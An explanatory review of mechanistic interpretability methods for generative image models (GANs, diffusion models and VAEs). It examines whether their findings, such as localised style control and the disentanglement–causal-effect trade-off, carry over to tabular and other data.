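# Do interpretability findings from image-generating models hold for other kinds of data?

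## Generative models, circuits and the question of transfer

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using learned weights, and passes on new numbers, called activations. Training sets the weights automatically, so the people who build a network know how it was trained but not what it learned. A generative model is a network trained to produce or reconstruct data rather than to label it. Each kind of data, such as images, text, sound, tables, time series or protein sequences, is called a modality.

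Much of the detailed research on the internals of generative models has used images. But practitioners already use some of the same models on tables, to fill in missing values, detect anomalies and generate synthetic records, as Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*. If the findings from images do not hold for tables, advice based on them may be wrong there.

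### Features, circuits and causes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network's decision-making. Someone must be able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

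Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, which examines InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. In their usage, a feature is a property of the input to which a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons, responds. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their best-documented example is a family of curve detectors, which are neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The weights from a simpler curve detector to one of these neurons form a 5×5 grid, in which the strong positive weights trace a curve. At each point on the curve, simpler detectors with a similar orientation excite the neuron, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Olah and colleagues tested this interpretation by setting all the weights by hand to match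 it, and the handmade detector behaved much like the trained one.

Few neurons are this easy to interpret. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

A neuron can respond to curves without affecting the model's output. Researchers therefore try to separate what an activation correlates with from what it causes, and their tools differ mainly in whether they can establish correlation or causation.

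### Four basic tools

Probing tests what information a network's activations contain. The researcher freezes the network, collects its activations at some layer, and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a property of the input from them. If the classifier can tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, the layer carries information about position. Later layers may not use that information, however. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) notes the practical drawback that every property needs its own labelled data and classifier.

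Ablation is the simplest causal test. The researcher sets some activations to zero, or to their average over the dataset, and checks how the model's output changes. The test is imprecise because one activation may carry several kinds of information, and ablation removes them all.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both sentences are in English and concern a landmark's location, so a shift points to components that handle the landmark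 itself. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate the components that track language.

The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose the model needs both components A and B to answer correctly. Patching a correct activation for A into a failing run changes nothing, because B is still wrong, but patching a wrong activation for A into a working run breaks it. If either component is enough alone, a correct A fixes the failing run and a wrong A does no harm to the working one. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result is evidence only about the distribution of inputs used to produce it. This caution is even more important when someone applies a result from photographs to bank records.

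Sparse autoencoders address superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network trained on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder E expands n activations into a much longer list of features, and its decoder D rebuilds the original activations x from that list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the standard quantity that training minimises:

‖x − D(E(x))‖² + λ‖E(x)‖₁

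The squared difference penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term, the sum of the sizes of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, pushes most features to zero on any given input. The few that remain active often correspond to something a person can name, such as a grammatical structure. Features are easier to name for some kinds of data than for others. A researcher can look at the images or read the sentences that activate a feature most strongly, but interpreting table rows or protein sequences takes expertise.

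### How three generative models work

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. After training, the user keeps only the generator. A plain GAN has no component that maps an existing image back to the random numbers that would produce it, which makes some experiments harder.

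A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to an image. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the same network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion also pass the user's description through a text encoder, whose output guides the denoising. Because the network runs many times for each image, a component may matter at one stage of denoising and not at another.

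A variational autoencoder, or VAE, compresses and reconstructs. Its encoder turns an input x into a short list of latent dimensions. For each dimension i it outputs a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and the model draws a random value zᵢ from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. The decoder turns the list of drawn values into a reconstruction x̂. With squared error as the measure of reconstruction, training minimises

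Loss(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + β · KL, where KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1)

with the squared error averaged over the random draws. The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², rewards latent values that preserve the input. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distributions lie from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and spread 1. It is zero when every μᵢ is 0 and every σᵢ is 1, that is, when the latent values are pure noise and depend on nothing in the input. By keeping all inputs near one known distribution, the KL term also makes generation possible: a user can draw fresh values from the standard normal distribution and decode them into a new example.

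Suppose a VAE with one latent dimension is trained on four-pixel images. In half of them the top two pixels are white (1) and the bottom two are black (0), and the other half are upside down. For an image of the first kind, suppose the encoder outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and the decoder returns 0.9 for the white pixels and 0.1 for the black ones. The reconstruction term is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 and the KL term is about 0.82, so with β = 1 the loss is 0.86. If the encoder instead transmits nothing, by outputting μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the KL term is zero. The decoder's best output is then 0.5 for each pixel, which gives a loss of 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 whatever the value of β. Using the latent dimension therefore gives the lower loss when β = 1, but when β = 4 it raises the loss to 3.31, and transmitting nothing is better. Researchers call this outcome posterior collapse, in which the latent dimension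 carries no information about the input and the decoder ignores it.

A VAE with β above 1 is a β-VAE. Its inventors raised β hoping that each latent dimension would encode a single generative factor, a property varied to produce the data, such as the position of a shape. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) explain the mechanism in terms of information in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*. The KL term, averaged over the data, limits how much information the latent dimensions can carry about the input. A higher β penalizes this term more heavily, so the model stops using its less informative dimensions and concentrates the remaining information in a few active ones.

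How strongly a given β constrains the model depends on the input. If the example is enlarged to sixteen pixels, with the top half white, the loss at β = 4 is 4.00 when the model transmits nothing and 3.43 when it uses the latent dimension. The model therefore keeps the latent dimension at a setting that made it collapse for the smaller image, although both images contain the same single fact. Averaging the error over the inputs instead of summing it also changes the effect of β. The same β may therefore constrain models to different degrees in two studies or on two kinds of data.

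The causal tools work on a VAE with little change. Roy and colleagues (2025) replace a neuron's activation on one image with its activation on another and observe how the reconstruction changes. They also vary one latent dimension at a time and measure the effect on the output.

### Four inputs side by side

In the mathematics above, x is a list of numbers, whatever they stand for. The table compares what they stand for in four cases. The image example has the format of dSprites, a standard set of simple computer-drawn shapes, and the tabular data example is a row from Adult Income, a dataset of census records.

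| Input | Count of numbers | What one number means | Do neighbours matter? | Do all share a type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 black-and-white image | 4,096 | Brightness at one position | Yes, in two directions | Yes |
| Row of Adult Income | About 100 after encoding | Depends on the column | Mostly no; column order is arbitrary | No |
| Sentence of 20 words | About 20 or a few more | Which entry of a vocabulary stands here | Yes, in order, and often at a distance | Yes, but as labels, not amounts |
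| One second of speech | 16,000 at a common recording rate | Air pressure at one instant | Yes, in time | Yes |

A value of 0.7 in a greyscale image is a fairly bright spot, wherever it occurs. In a table row, its meaning depends on the column. Researchers usually rescale numerical columns to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 0.7 means an age somewhat above average in the age column and somewhat more hours than average in the column for weekly working hours. They usually split a categorical column such as marital status into one column per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 elsewhere. The data in those columns never contain 0.7, though a decoder may well output it. This splitting is also why a census record with a modest number of questions can become about 100 inputs.

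The numbers a language model receives as input only identify words. Word number 7 in the vocabulary is no closer in meaning to number 8 than to number 8,000. The model immediately replaces each number with a long learned list of numbers and does all further computation on those lists. Changing an input slightly, which is easy with a pixel, therefore has no direct equivalent for a word. Sound is more like images in this respect, but a listener can learn nothing from a single pressure value, and many models instead receive a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A spectrogram looks like an image, but its two axes are not interchangeable, because moving a pattern sideways shifts the sound in time and moving it up changes the pitch.

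Tables also differ in whether the order of their columns matters. Credit Default, a dataset of bank customers, has columns for the bills of successive months, and neighbouring columns among these depend on each other in order. The contrast between images and tables therefore describes typical cases.

### What would count as transfer

Sharkey and colleagues observe that by 2025 the vast majority of mechanistic work had covered three families of models, one of convolutional image models and two of text models, named after BERT and GPT. They call it "a somewhat open question" how far the results generalise to other models and contexts. Part of the reason is historical. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that early work on network internals developed in separate language and vision communities, which often treated related questions as separate lines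 of research. Their survey lists transfer beyond transformers, the architecture behind most language models, among the open problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that some circuits appear across models, but many are specific to one model or task.

Sharkey and colleagues separate the transfer of methods from the transfer of conclusions. Activation patching, for example, can work on a model of tabular data and still reveal an organisation unlike anything in an image model. Conclusions also differ in how abstract they are, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) raises the prior question of what makes two circuits "the same". A curve detector cannot reappear in a model of bank records, which contain no curves, but superposition could. Statements such as "raising β weakens the influence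 of each latent dimension" or "one kind of VAE keeps its factors more separate than another" could also hold there. Anyone asking whether an image finding transfers therefore first has to specify how abstract the claim is meant to be.

Roy and colleagues tested this question directly in a 2026 preprint and stated in its subtitle that image-domain interpretability "fails" on tabular data.

### Modality, architecture and objective

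When two models differ internally, a difference in data is only one possible explanation. Their architectures, the way their units are connected, may also differ. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so its structure reflects which pixels are near each other. In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from all units in the previous layer, and nothing in the structure indicates which inputs are neighbours. The training objectives may differ too. Predicting the next word, removing noise, labelling and reconstructing each favour a different internal organisation.

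Comparisons between image and language models usually change the kind of data, the architecture and the training objective together. Lin and colleagues report one such contrast. In language models, causal experiments traced the recall of facts largely to the middle layers. In text-to-image diffusion models, similar experiments showed that visual concepts such as artistic style were spread across the layers of the denoising network, though localised in the text encoder. This difference could come from the data, from comparing a transformer with a different kind of network, or from comparing next-word prediction with denoising. The contrast is therefore not enough to conclude that visual knowledge is more diffuse than verbal knowledge.

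Architecture alone may produce a contrast just as large. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares text models with two designs of attention, which moves information between words in a transformer through parallel units called heads. In one design, each head has its own full set of components. In the other, groups of heads share some of them. Across three well-studied tasks and six model sizes, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, circuits in the sharing design were concentrated in one or two heads, while circuits in the other design were spread over tens to hundreds. Six sizes make a small sample, and models with different attention designs often differ in other ways too. But all the models processed text, so the type of data does not explain the difference. A researcher comparing a text model of one design with a sound model of the other could easily have attributed the difference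 to sound.

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks form similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image networks with different architectures, and saw some low-level features recur when the training photographs changed. They call this evidence anecdotal. It supports transfer between architectures, but because all of it comes from vision, it doesn't test transfer to other kinds of data.

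A clean test of modality would keep architecture and objective fixed and change only the data. The 2026 experiment by Roy and colleagues comes close. They train the same five versions of the VAE on images and on tables, using fully connected networks with ten latent dimensions throughout, although the image networks have hidden layers twice as wide. They also run an image dataset through the new procedure instead of relying on older image results, which came from convolutional encoders. But no design of this kind can change the modality one property at a time. Replacing shapes with census records removes the dependence between neighbouring pixels, the shared type and redundancy of the inputs, and the artificial way the benchmark images were made, and any of these changes could account for a difference in the circuits.

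## Stating exactly what was found in image models

A finding from image models may be one of four kinds of claim. A method claim is that a technique works, for example that activation patching locates the parts of a model that produce an effect. A property claim is about trained models in general, for example that they use superposition. A ranking claim is that one architecture scores higher than another, for example that a β-VAE separates the factors of a dataset better than a standard VAE. A component claim is that a specific part of a specific model does a certain job, for example that two layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 control artistic style.

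Each of these can transfer without the others. A method may work on new data even though the conclusions it supported in images do not hold there. A method may also fail on new data because it relied on something that only images have, even though the property it revealed in images is still present. Papers often make several of these claims at once, so someone who wants to know whether a result holds for tables has to separate them first.

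### Units that control objects in GANs

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for units in a GAN's generator that control recognisable objects. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer, with a separate activation at each position, which together form a small map of the image. *On the Units of GANs* (2019) gives the example of a GAN that draws a door on a building but not in a tree. Such a generator might contain units that correspond to doors and buildings, or it might only reproduce patterns of pixels.

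In the first of the method's two phases, a segmentation network labels the pixels of each generated image by object, and the researchers compare these labels with each unit's map, enlarged to the size of the image. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis* (2020) gives the score as the area where the unit is active and the object is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true, with both areas averaged over many images. If a unit is strongly active on 300 pixels, trees cover 400, and 200 pixels belong to both, the score is 200/500, or 0.4.

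A high score shows only a correlation, so in the second phase the researchers intervene. They switch the matching units off, then force them on, and compare how much of the object appears in the two images. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey of GAN research, they average this difference over locations and images. Bau and colleagues found that such interventions could control objects in the output, and that switching off the units that caused visible flaws could improve a GAN's images.

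The procedure cannot run unmodified on a model of bank records. A table row has no regions for a segmentation network to label, and the units of a fully connected network do not form spatial maps. The claim that some units control identifiable parts of the output still makes sense for tables. A researcher could switch units off and record which columns change, but would need a new way to choose in advance which units to try.

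### Locating style, objects and facts in text-to-image models

Early versions of Stable Diffusion remove noise with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. Cross-attention layers inside the U-Net bring in information from the encoded prompt. Researchers wanted to know which layers a model needs to produce a given style or object, partly because they hoped to edit only those layers.

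Their first tool was causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher corrupts the encoded prompt so that the image no longer shows what the user asked for, then copies one layer's activations from the uncorrupted run into the corrupted one. If the original image returns, the layer counts as causal. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reports that in the text encoder, restoring the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject recovered the image in most cases, but restoring the fourth or fifth did not. In the U-Net, by contrast, many layers were causal. Lin and colleagues base their contrast with language models on these findings.

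In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer models and got different results. They introduced another intervention, LocoGen, which gives most cross-attention layers the original prompt, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", but gives a short run of adjacent layers a prompt for an ordinary painting. If the Van Gogh style disappears, those layers control it. The researchers use an automatic score of how well the image matches a text to find the shortest run that has this effect.

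| Model | Text encoder | Causal layers in the text encoder | Causal layers in the U-Net | Where control starts, by LocoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One CLIP encoder | One | Many | Style: layer 8; objects and facts: layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One CLIP encoder | One | Many | Style and objects: layer 8; facts: layer 7 |
| SD-XL | Two CLIP-type encoders | No single one | About 5% of layers | Style and facts: layer 45 of 70; objects: layer 15 |
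| DeepFloyd | T5, a language model | No single one | No strong ones | Depends on the prompt |

"Facts" here are things such as who the current British monarch is. In DeepFloyd, the layers controlling that fact started at layer 6, and those controlling who is president of the United States started at layer 12. Five people checked 132 pairs of images, 33 for each model tested, and confirmed the effect of the chosen layers 92.58% of the time.

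In Stable Diffusion 1.5, causal tracing suggests that style is spread through the U-Net, while LocoGen locates control of style in two adjacent layers. These results are compatible because the interventions differ. Restoring a layer's activations also restores whatever earlier layers contributed to them, so many layers can pass the tracing test. LocoGen changes only what the chosen layers receive from the prompt, but it searches only adjacent layers, so it cannot find a pair that is far apart. A claim that knowledge is "localised" or "distributed" is therefore incomplete without the intervention that produced it. Barez and colleagues add that transformers can represent the same information redundantly, in components that vary with the input, so a location could also depend on the prompt.

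OpenJourney has an architecture like that of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and was fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, another image generator. Its control locations are the same as those in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so Basu and colleagues infer that locations depend more on architecture than on training data. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so OpenJourney may have kept the locations it began with. The two datasets were also not very different, since both consist of images with captions.

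Finding the layers that control a style or fact did not always make it possible to change that style or fact. Rewriting those layers' weights removed styles and updated facts in every model in the study except DeepFloyd. Basu and colleagues attribute this failure to how DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, processes the prompt. The edit targets the last word of the subject. In a CLIP encoder, that word collects most of the relevant information because CLIP processes the prompt from left to right. T5 processes the prompt in both directions and places some of the information in later words.

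### Sparse autoencoders and the current state of these claims

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, previously used on language models, to SDXL Turbo, a version of SD-XL distilled to produce an image in one to four steps. They ran the model on 1.5 million captions, recorded activations at four of its eleven cross-attention blocks, and trained autoencoders with 5,120 features per block. To test the features, they ran the model twice from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", and moved features from one run into the other.

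For the same amount of change to the image, features produced a closer match to the requested edit than individual neurons in all nine kinds of edit except deleting an object. This qualifies the finding from GANs, because single neurons in this diffusion model gave usable results but learned combinations of them worked better. Copying the whole difference in activations was also highly effective, so part of the advantage of sparse features is the fine control they allow.

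Surkov and colleagues also found that features from one block mattered most for colour, material, background and style, and features from another for objects and details. A third block seemed to control overall composition when they edited images by hand, but their automatic procedure rarely selected it, so the evidence for its role is mixed. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained an intervention to add spectacles to people and characters drawn by the same model, SDXL Turbo. It worked in the early blocks of the U-Net for a picture of Simba, but worked best in the late ones for Jack Sparrow. They tried only a few prompts, but the results show that the best place to intervene can change even when the model and the concept stay the same.

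Newer image generators often replace the U-Net with a stack of transformer blocks, called a diffusion transformer. Some broad findings about what each component does also hold for these models. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which cross-attention layers brought in the content of the prompt and self-attention layers had more to do with spatial layout, and notes similar patterns in transformers. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes a method that finds the blocks holding particular knowledge in several such models. Fine-tuning only those blocks disturbed unrelated behaviour less. Knowledge can therefore be localised in diffusion transformers too, but the layer numbers that LocoGen found are specific to individual models.

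Sparse autoencoders also carry over to image models. *Revelio* (2024) reports that they work across diffusion architectures, layers and denoising steps. In the largest comparison, *D-Scope* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders on two diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the type of autoencoder and the preparation of its input. For a request such as "red dress", they searched for the feature whose most strongly activating image patches best matched the text, then strengthened that feature inside the region of the dress. They compared the result with a reference edit that uses the full difference in activations between the original image and one generated from the desired prompt. With the best autoencoder for each model, a single feature achieved 86% of the reference edit's gain on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt. These figures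 are optimistic, because the researchers used whichever edit strength scored highest in each case.

Xu and colleagues also report that one sparse autoencoder reproduced 99.97% of the variance in the activations, although only 1.5% of its features were in use. Only 0.5% of the features they sampled were active in enough images to be interpreted. Good reconstruction alone therefore does not show that a sparse autoencoder trained on a model of another modality has found interpretable features. Even features that are often active may not match the concepts a user cares about, so *CASL* (2026) adds a step that uses labelled examples to link features to human concepts.

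The autoencoders also transferred between models without retraining. Surkov and colleagues' autoencoders, trained on one-step generation, still reconstructed activations well in the original SD-XL, which takes 20 steps. Xu and colleagues reused the SANA-Sprint autoencoders on SANA, the model it was distilled from, which takes more steps, and again reached 86% of the reference gain. In both cases one model was made from the other, which is probably why their internal representations are similar. The results are therefore weak evidence about unrelated models, and no evidence about other kinds of data.

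*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines how concepts develop over successive denoising steps, which a one-step model cannot show. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues listed extracting circuits for particular tasks as an open problem for models that combine images and text. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) have since traced circuits in diffusion transformers, using auxiliary networks that describe how sparse features change as they pass through a layer. These circuits reproduce a known shift during denoising, from computation driven by the prompt to computation driven by the partly formed image. The paper offers only candidate mechanisms for how the models attach attributes to the right objects.

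### Six VAEs trained on five image datasets

Roy and colleagues (2025) compared VAE architectures across image datasets under one protocol, which none of this work on diffusion models does. They trained six architectures on five datasets, with three random seeds per combination, for a total of 90 runs. All the models have a convolutional encoder and decoder, and the continuous ones have ten latent dimensions. Roy and colleagues built their 2026 comparison with tabular data on the same framework.

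Besides the standard VAE and a β-VAE with β = 4, the study includes four variants:

- FactorVAE uses a second network to estimate how strongly the latent dimensions depend on each other, and penalises that dependence.
- β-TC-VAE splits the KL term into three parts that can have different weights.
- DIP-VAE-II penalises correlation between latent dimensions.
- VQ-VAE replaces continuous latent values with entries from a learned codebook, here one of 512 entries.

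Roy and colleagues gave all three parts of the β-TC-VAE's KL term a weight of 1. The parts then add up to the ordinary KL term, so the researchers in effect trained the standard VAE twice. This is consistent with the two models' nearly identical CES values on dSprites, 8.231 and 8.234.

The main results concern causal effect strength (CES) and DCI. CES is how much the output changes when the researcher moves one latent dimension. DCI is a disentanglement score that is higher when each dimension helps predict only one factor. The last column of the table gives the correlation between CES and DCI across the continuous architectures.

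| Dataset | Images | Factors | DCI, standard VAE → β-VAE | CES, standard VAE → β-VAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 737,280 | 5 | 0.100 → 0.305 | 8.23 → 5.02 | −0.95 (p = 0.014) |
| 3DShapes (coloured solids in a room) | 480,000 | 6 | 0.669 → 0.805 | 22.85 → 18.84 | −0.98 (p = 0.023) |
| MPI3D (objects, near-realistic) | 1,036,800 | 7 | No valid score | 4.72 → 2.62 | None |
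| CelebA (faces) | 162,770 | 10 | 0.099 → 0.087 | 15.86 → 14.85 | 0.18 (p = 0.77) |
| SmallNORB (grey-scale objects) | 24,300 | 5 | 0.268 → 0.223 | 3.40 → 2.37 | 0.49 (p = 0.40) |

On dSprites and 3DShapes, architectures with better disentanglement have weaker causal effects. Roy and colleagues call this the CES–DCI trade-off and attribute it to the pressure a high β puts on less informative dimensions. Their conclusion extends the trade-off to all five datasets, but their tests support it on only two. They could not test it on MPI3D because DCI gave infinite values when latent dimensions carried no information.

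Even the two strong correlations are based on very few points. The dSprites correlation uses five, and without the β-VAE, the published averages give only about −0.42. On 3DShapes, the published averages reproduce the reported −0.98 only if DIP-VAE-II is left out. One of that model's three seeds gave an invalid DCI, and including the average of the other two gives a correlation of about −0.92. Stated carefully, the finding is that the β-VAE had weaker causal effects and better disentanglement than the standard VAE on two synthetic datasets with independent factors.

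A sweep of β on dSprites gives more direct support:

| β | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.094 | 0.137 | 0.471 | 0.384 | 0.573 |
| CES | 8.12 | 7.03 | 4.76 | 3.67 | 3.07 |

As β increases, CES falls at every step, while DCI rises overall but dips at β = 8. Roy and colleagues relate the dip to limited capacity, but the sweep used only one seed. At β = 4, the three seeds in the main experiment gave DCI values from 0.157 to 0.471, with the highest coming from the seed used in the sweep. The dip is well within that range. All three seeds beat the standard VAE's average of 0.100, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Increasing FactorVAE's penalty eightfold left DCI between 0.130 and 0.138 and hardly changed CES, so the trade-off found for β does not hold for disentanglement penalties in general.

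The study's second main claim is that the β-VAE has a capacity bottleneck. Roy and colleagues argue that β = 4 makes the model stop using some of its ten dimensions, leaving enough for five or six factors but too few for seven or ten. Their measurements fit this poorly. They count a dimension as active if its CES is above 1, and by that count the β-VAE kept all ten dimensions on CelebA, where its DCI fell. It kept eight on MPI3D, which has seven factors. On SmallNORB, which has only five, it kept seven and still did worse than the standard VAE. The bottleneck remains a hypothesis even for images, because the researchers acknowledge that every continuous model in the study had ten latent dimensions. A proper test would vary that number while keeping the dataset fixed.

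A claim about a method can fail even within a single modality, as it did with the VQ-VAE. On dSprites, the VQ-VAE had the best reconstructions of the six models, but its CES was only 0.166, against 8.231 for the standard VAE. Roy and colleagues describe its CES as near zero on every dataset, but it reached 9.424 on 3DShapes and was about half the standard VAE's value on SmallNORB. The low CES on dSprites reflects a mismatch between the intervention and the model. After a small change to a latent value, the model replaces the value with the nearest codebook entry, which is often the same entry as before, so the output does not change. Roy and colleagues suggest swapping codebook entries instead. The same problem may arise with any model that has discrete internal codes, whatever data it processes.

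The study also found that, in a β-VAE trained on dSprites, the first two convolutional layers accounted for about 0.14 and 0.12 of the effect of changing the shape, while the third accounted for only 0.001. Changing the other factors gave almost the same values. Roy and colleagues conclude that early layers extract general information and that dimensions specialise only at the final projection into the latent space. But the encoder is a plain sequence of layers, so everything that reaches the latent dimensions also passes through the third layer. That layer's low value probably comes from how the measure divides up the effect. A fully connected encoder has no equivalent of these convolutional layers, so the most that could transfer to tables is the claim that specialisation appears at the latent layer.

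### Differences among image datasets

Claims about how the architectures rank are the least reliable, because the order changes from one image dataset to the next. The β-VAE had the highest DCI on dSprites, DIP-VAE-II on 3DShapes and the standard VAE on CelebA. On SmallNORB, the standard VAE and the β-TC-VAE were nearly tied for first. For MPI3D, Roy and colleagues used another score, the mutual information gap, which measures how much more the best latent dimension reveals about a factor than the second best. They name FactorVAE as the best model on MPI3D, but in their results it comes fourth among the continuous models and DIP-VAE-II comes first. The ranking also depends on the score. On 3DShapes, where DIP-VAE-II had the highest DCI, the β-VAE had the highest mutual information gap, with 0.169 against 0.089 for DIP-VAE-II.

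Circuit modularity, the degree to which different factors act on different parts of the model, varies even more. These are the averages at the latent layer:

| Dataset | Standard VAE | β-VAE | FactorVAE | DIP-VAE-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes | 0.464 | 0.220 | 0.160 | 0.802 |
| CelebA | 0.241 | 0.352 | 0.086 | 0.676 |
| dSprites | 0.132 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| MPI3D | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.009 |
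| SmallNORB | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.026 |

The standard VAE's modularity is 58 times as high on 3DShapes as on SmallNORB, with the same architecture, objective and training procedure. Chance accounts for some of the variation, since one seed scored 0.036 on dSprites, where the average was 0.132. But the same seed scored 0.575 on 3DShapes and 0.014 on SmallNORB, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between those two datasets.

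Comparisons between architectures can also reverse from one dataset to another. The standard VAE is more modular than the β-VAE on four datasets but less modular on CelebA. DIP-VAE-II leads on both modularity and DCI on 3DShapes, but on CelebA it combines high modularity with the lowest DCI of the continuous models. Roy and colleagues suggest that on CelebA it forms separate circuits that each encode a mixture of correlated facial attributes. With only the 3DShapes results, a reader might have concluded that modular circuits go with disentangled dimensions.

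Pooling the datasets can also mislead. Across all the continuous models and datasets with valid scores, CES and DCI have a positive correlation of 0.53, even though they trade off within dSprites and within 3DShapes. Colour images produce larger differences in the output than black-and-white ones, which raises CES whatever the model has learned, and 3DShapes has both colour and easily separated factors. Adding tables to the pool could create or hide a correlation in the same way.

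These differences are a baseline for comparisons with other kinds of data. For example, if a standard VAE trained on census records had a modularity of 0.05, its score would be far from the 3DShapes score but between those for MPI3D and dSprites.

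## Choosing measures that mean the same in both modalities

That comparison assumes that a modularity of 0.05 means the same for census records as for pictures. But Roy and colleagues changed several of their formulas between the 2025 and 2026 studies. Even an unchanged formula can give different scores to two equally well-organised models if one has 4,096 pixels as inputs and the other has 11 columns. Comparing modalities requires measures that do not depend on the number of inputs, their units or how they are grouped.

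### Causal effect strength

To compute CES for latent dimension i, Roy and colleagues set the dimension to a series of values v, decode each time, and compare the new reconstruction x̂(v) with the original x̂. They then average the change:

- 2025: CESᵢ = average of ‖x̂(v) − x̂‖², with v running from −3 to +3
- 2026: CESᵢ = average of (1/n) Σⱼ |x̂ⱼ(v) − x̂ⱼ|, with v running from 3τᵢ below the dimension's mean to 3τᵢ above it

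Here n is the number of outputs and τᵢ is the dimension's "effective standard deviation", estimated from the encoder's output. In its discussion of limitations, the 2025 study describes CES as the Euclidean norm of the change (the square root of the squared change), so its published values may be on that scale.

Dividing by the number of outputs, n, keeps the measure from growing with n. If every output changes by 0.1, the summed squared change is about 41 for 4,096 pixels and 0.11 for 11 columns, but the mean absolute change is 0.1 for both.

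The other revision concerns the width of the sweep. If the decoder is locally linear, each output changes in proportion to the distance the latent value moves. In a sweep of evenly spaced values that reaches a distance h on either side of the mean, the average distance moved is h/2. The fixed sweep has h = 3 and the calibrated sweep has h = 3τᵢ, so

calibrated effect = τᵢ × fixed-sweep effect.

If τᵢ is 0.1, the dimension rarely leaves the range from −0.3 to 0.3, and the fixed sweep overstates its effect tenfold. For squared changes, the average is h²/3, so the sweep overstates the effect a hundredfold. These factors are approximate, because a real decoder is not linear over such distances and a latent value of 3 is far outside the range it was trained on.

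This correction is right only if τᵢ is the dimension's spread over the whole dataset. In an informative dimension, the spread σᵢ for a single input can be much smaller. Suppose a dimension takes values between about −2 and 2 over the dataset, and the encoder gives each input σᵢ = 0.1. A sweep based on σᵢ would cover only 0.3 on either side of the mean and understate the effect roughly tenfold. The understatement would be greatest for the dimensions that transmit the most precise information.

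A spread of 0.1 over the whole dataset would be surprising. Multiplying a dimension's latent values by a constant and dividing its incoming decoder weights by the same constant leaves every reconstruction unchanged but changes the KL term, which is lowest when the average of μᵢ² + σᵢ² over the dataset is 1. Training should therefore bring each dimension's overall spread close to 1, which makes the old sweep from −3 to 3 about right. A very small τᵢ is a reason to check which spread the code computes.

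Neither revision accounts for differences in units. A change of 0.15 in a pixel that runs from 0 to 1 is a slight change of grey. In a standardised age column, it is 0.15 standard deviations, or about two years if ages have a standard deviation of 13 years. Roy and colleagues call comparisons of CES across modalities "unconditionally valid" because the formula does not involve feature groups. But this means only that regrouping the inputs cannot change CES. Recording an unstandardised age in months instead of years would still make every change in that column twelve times as large.

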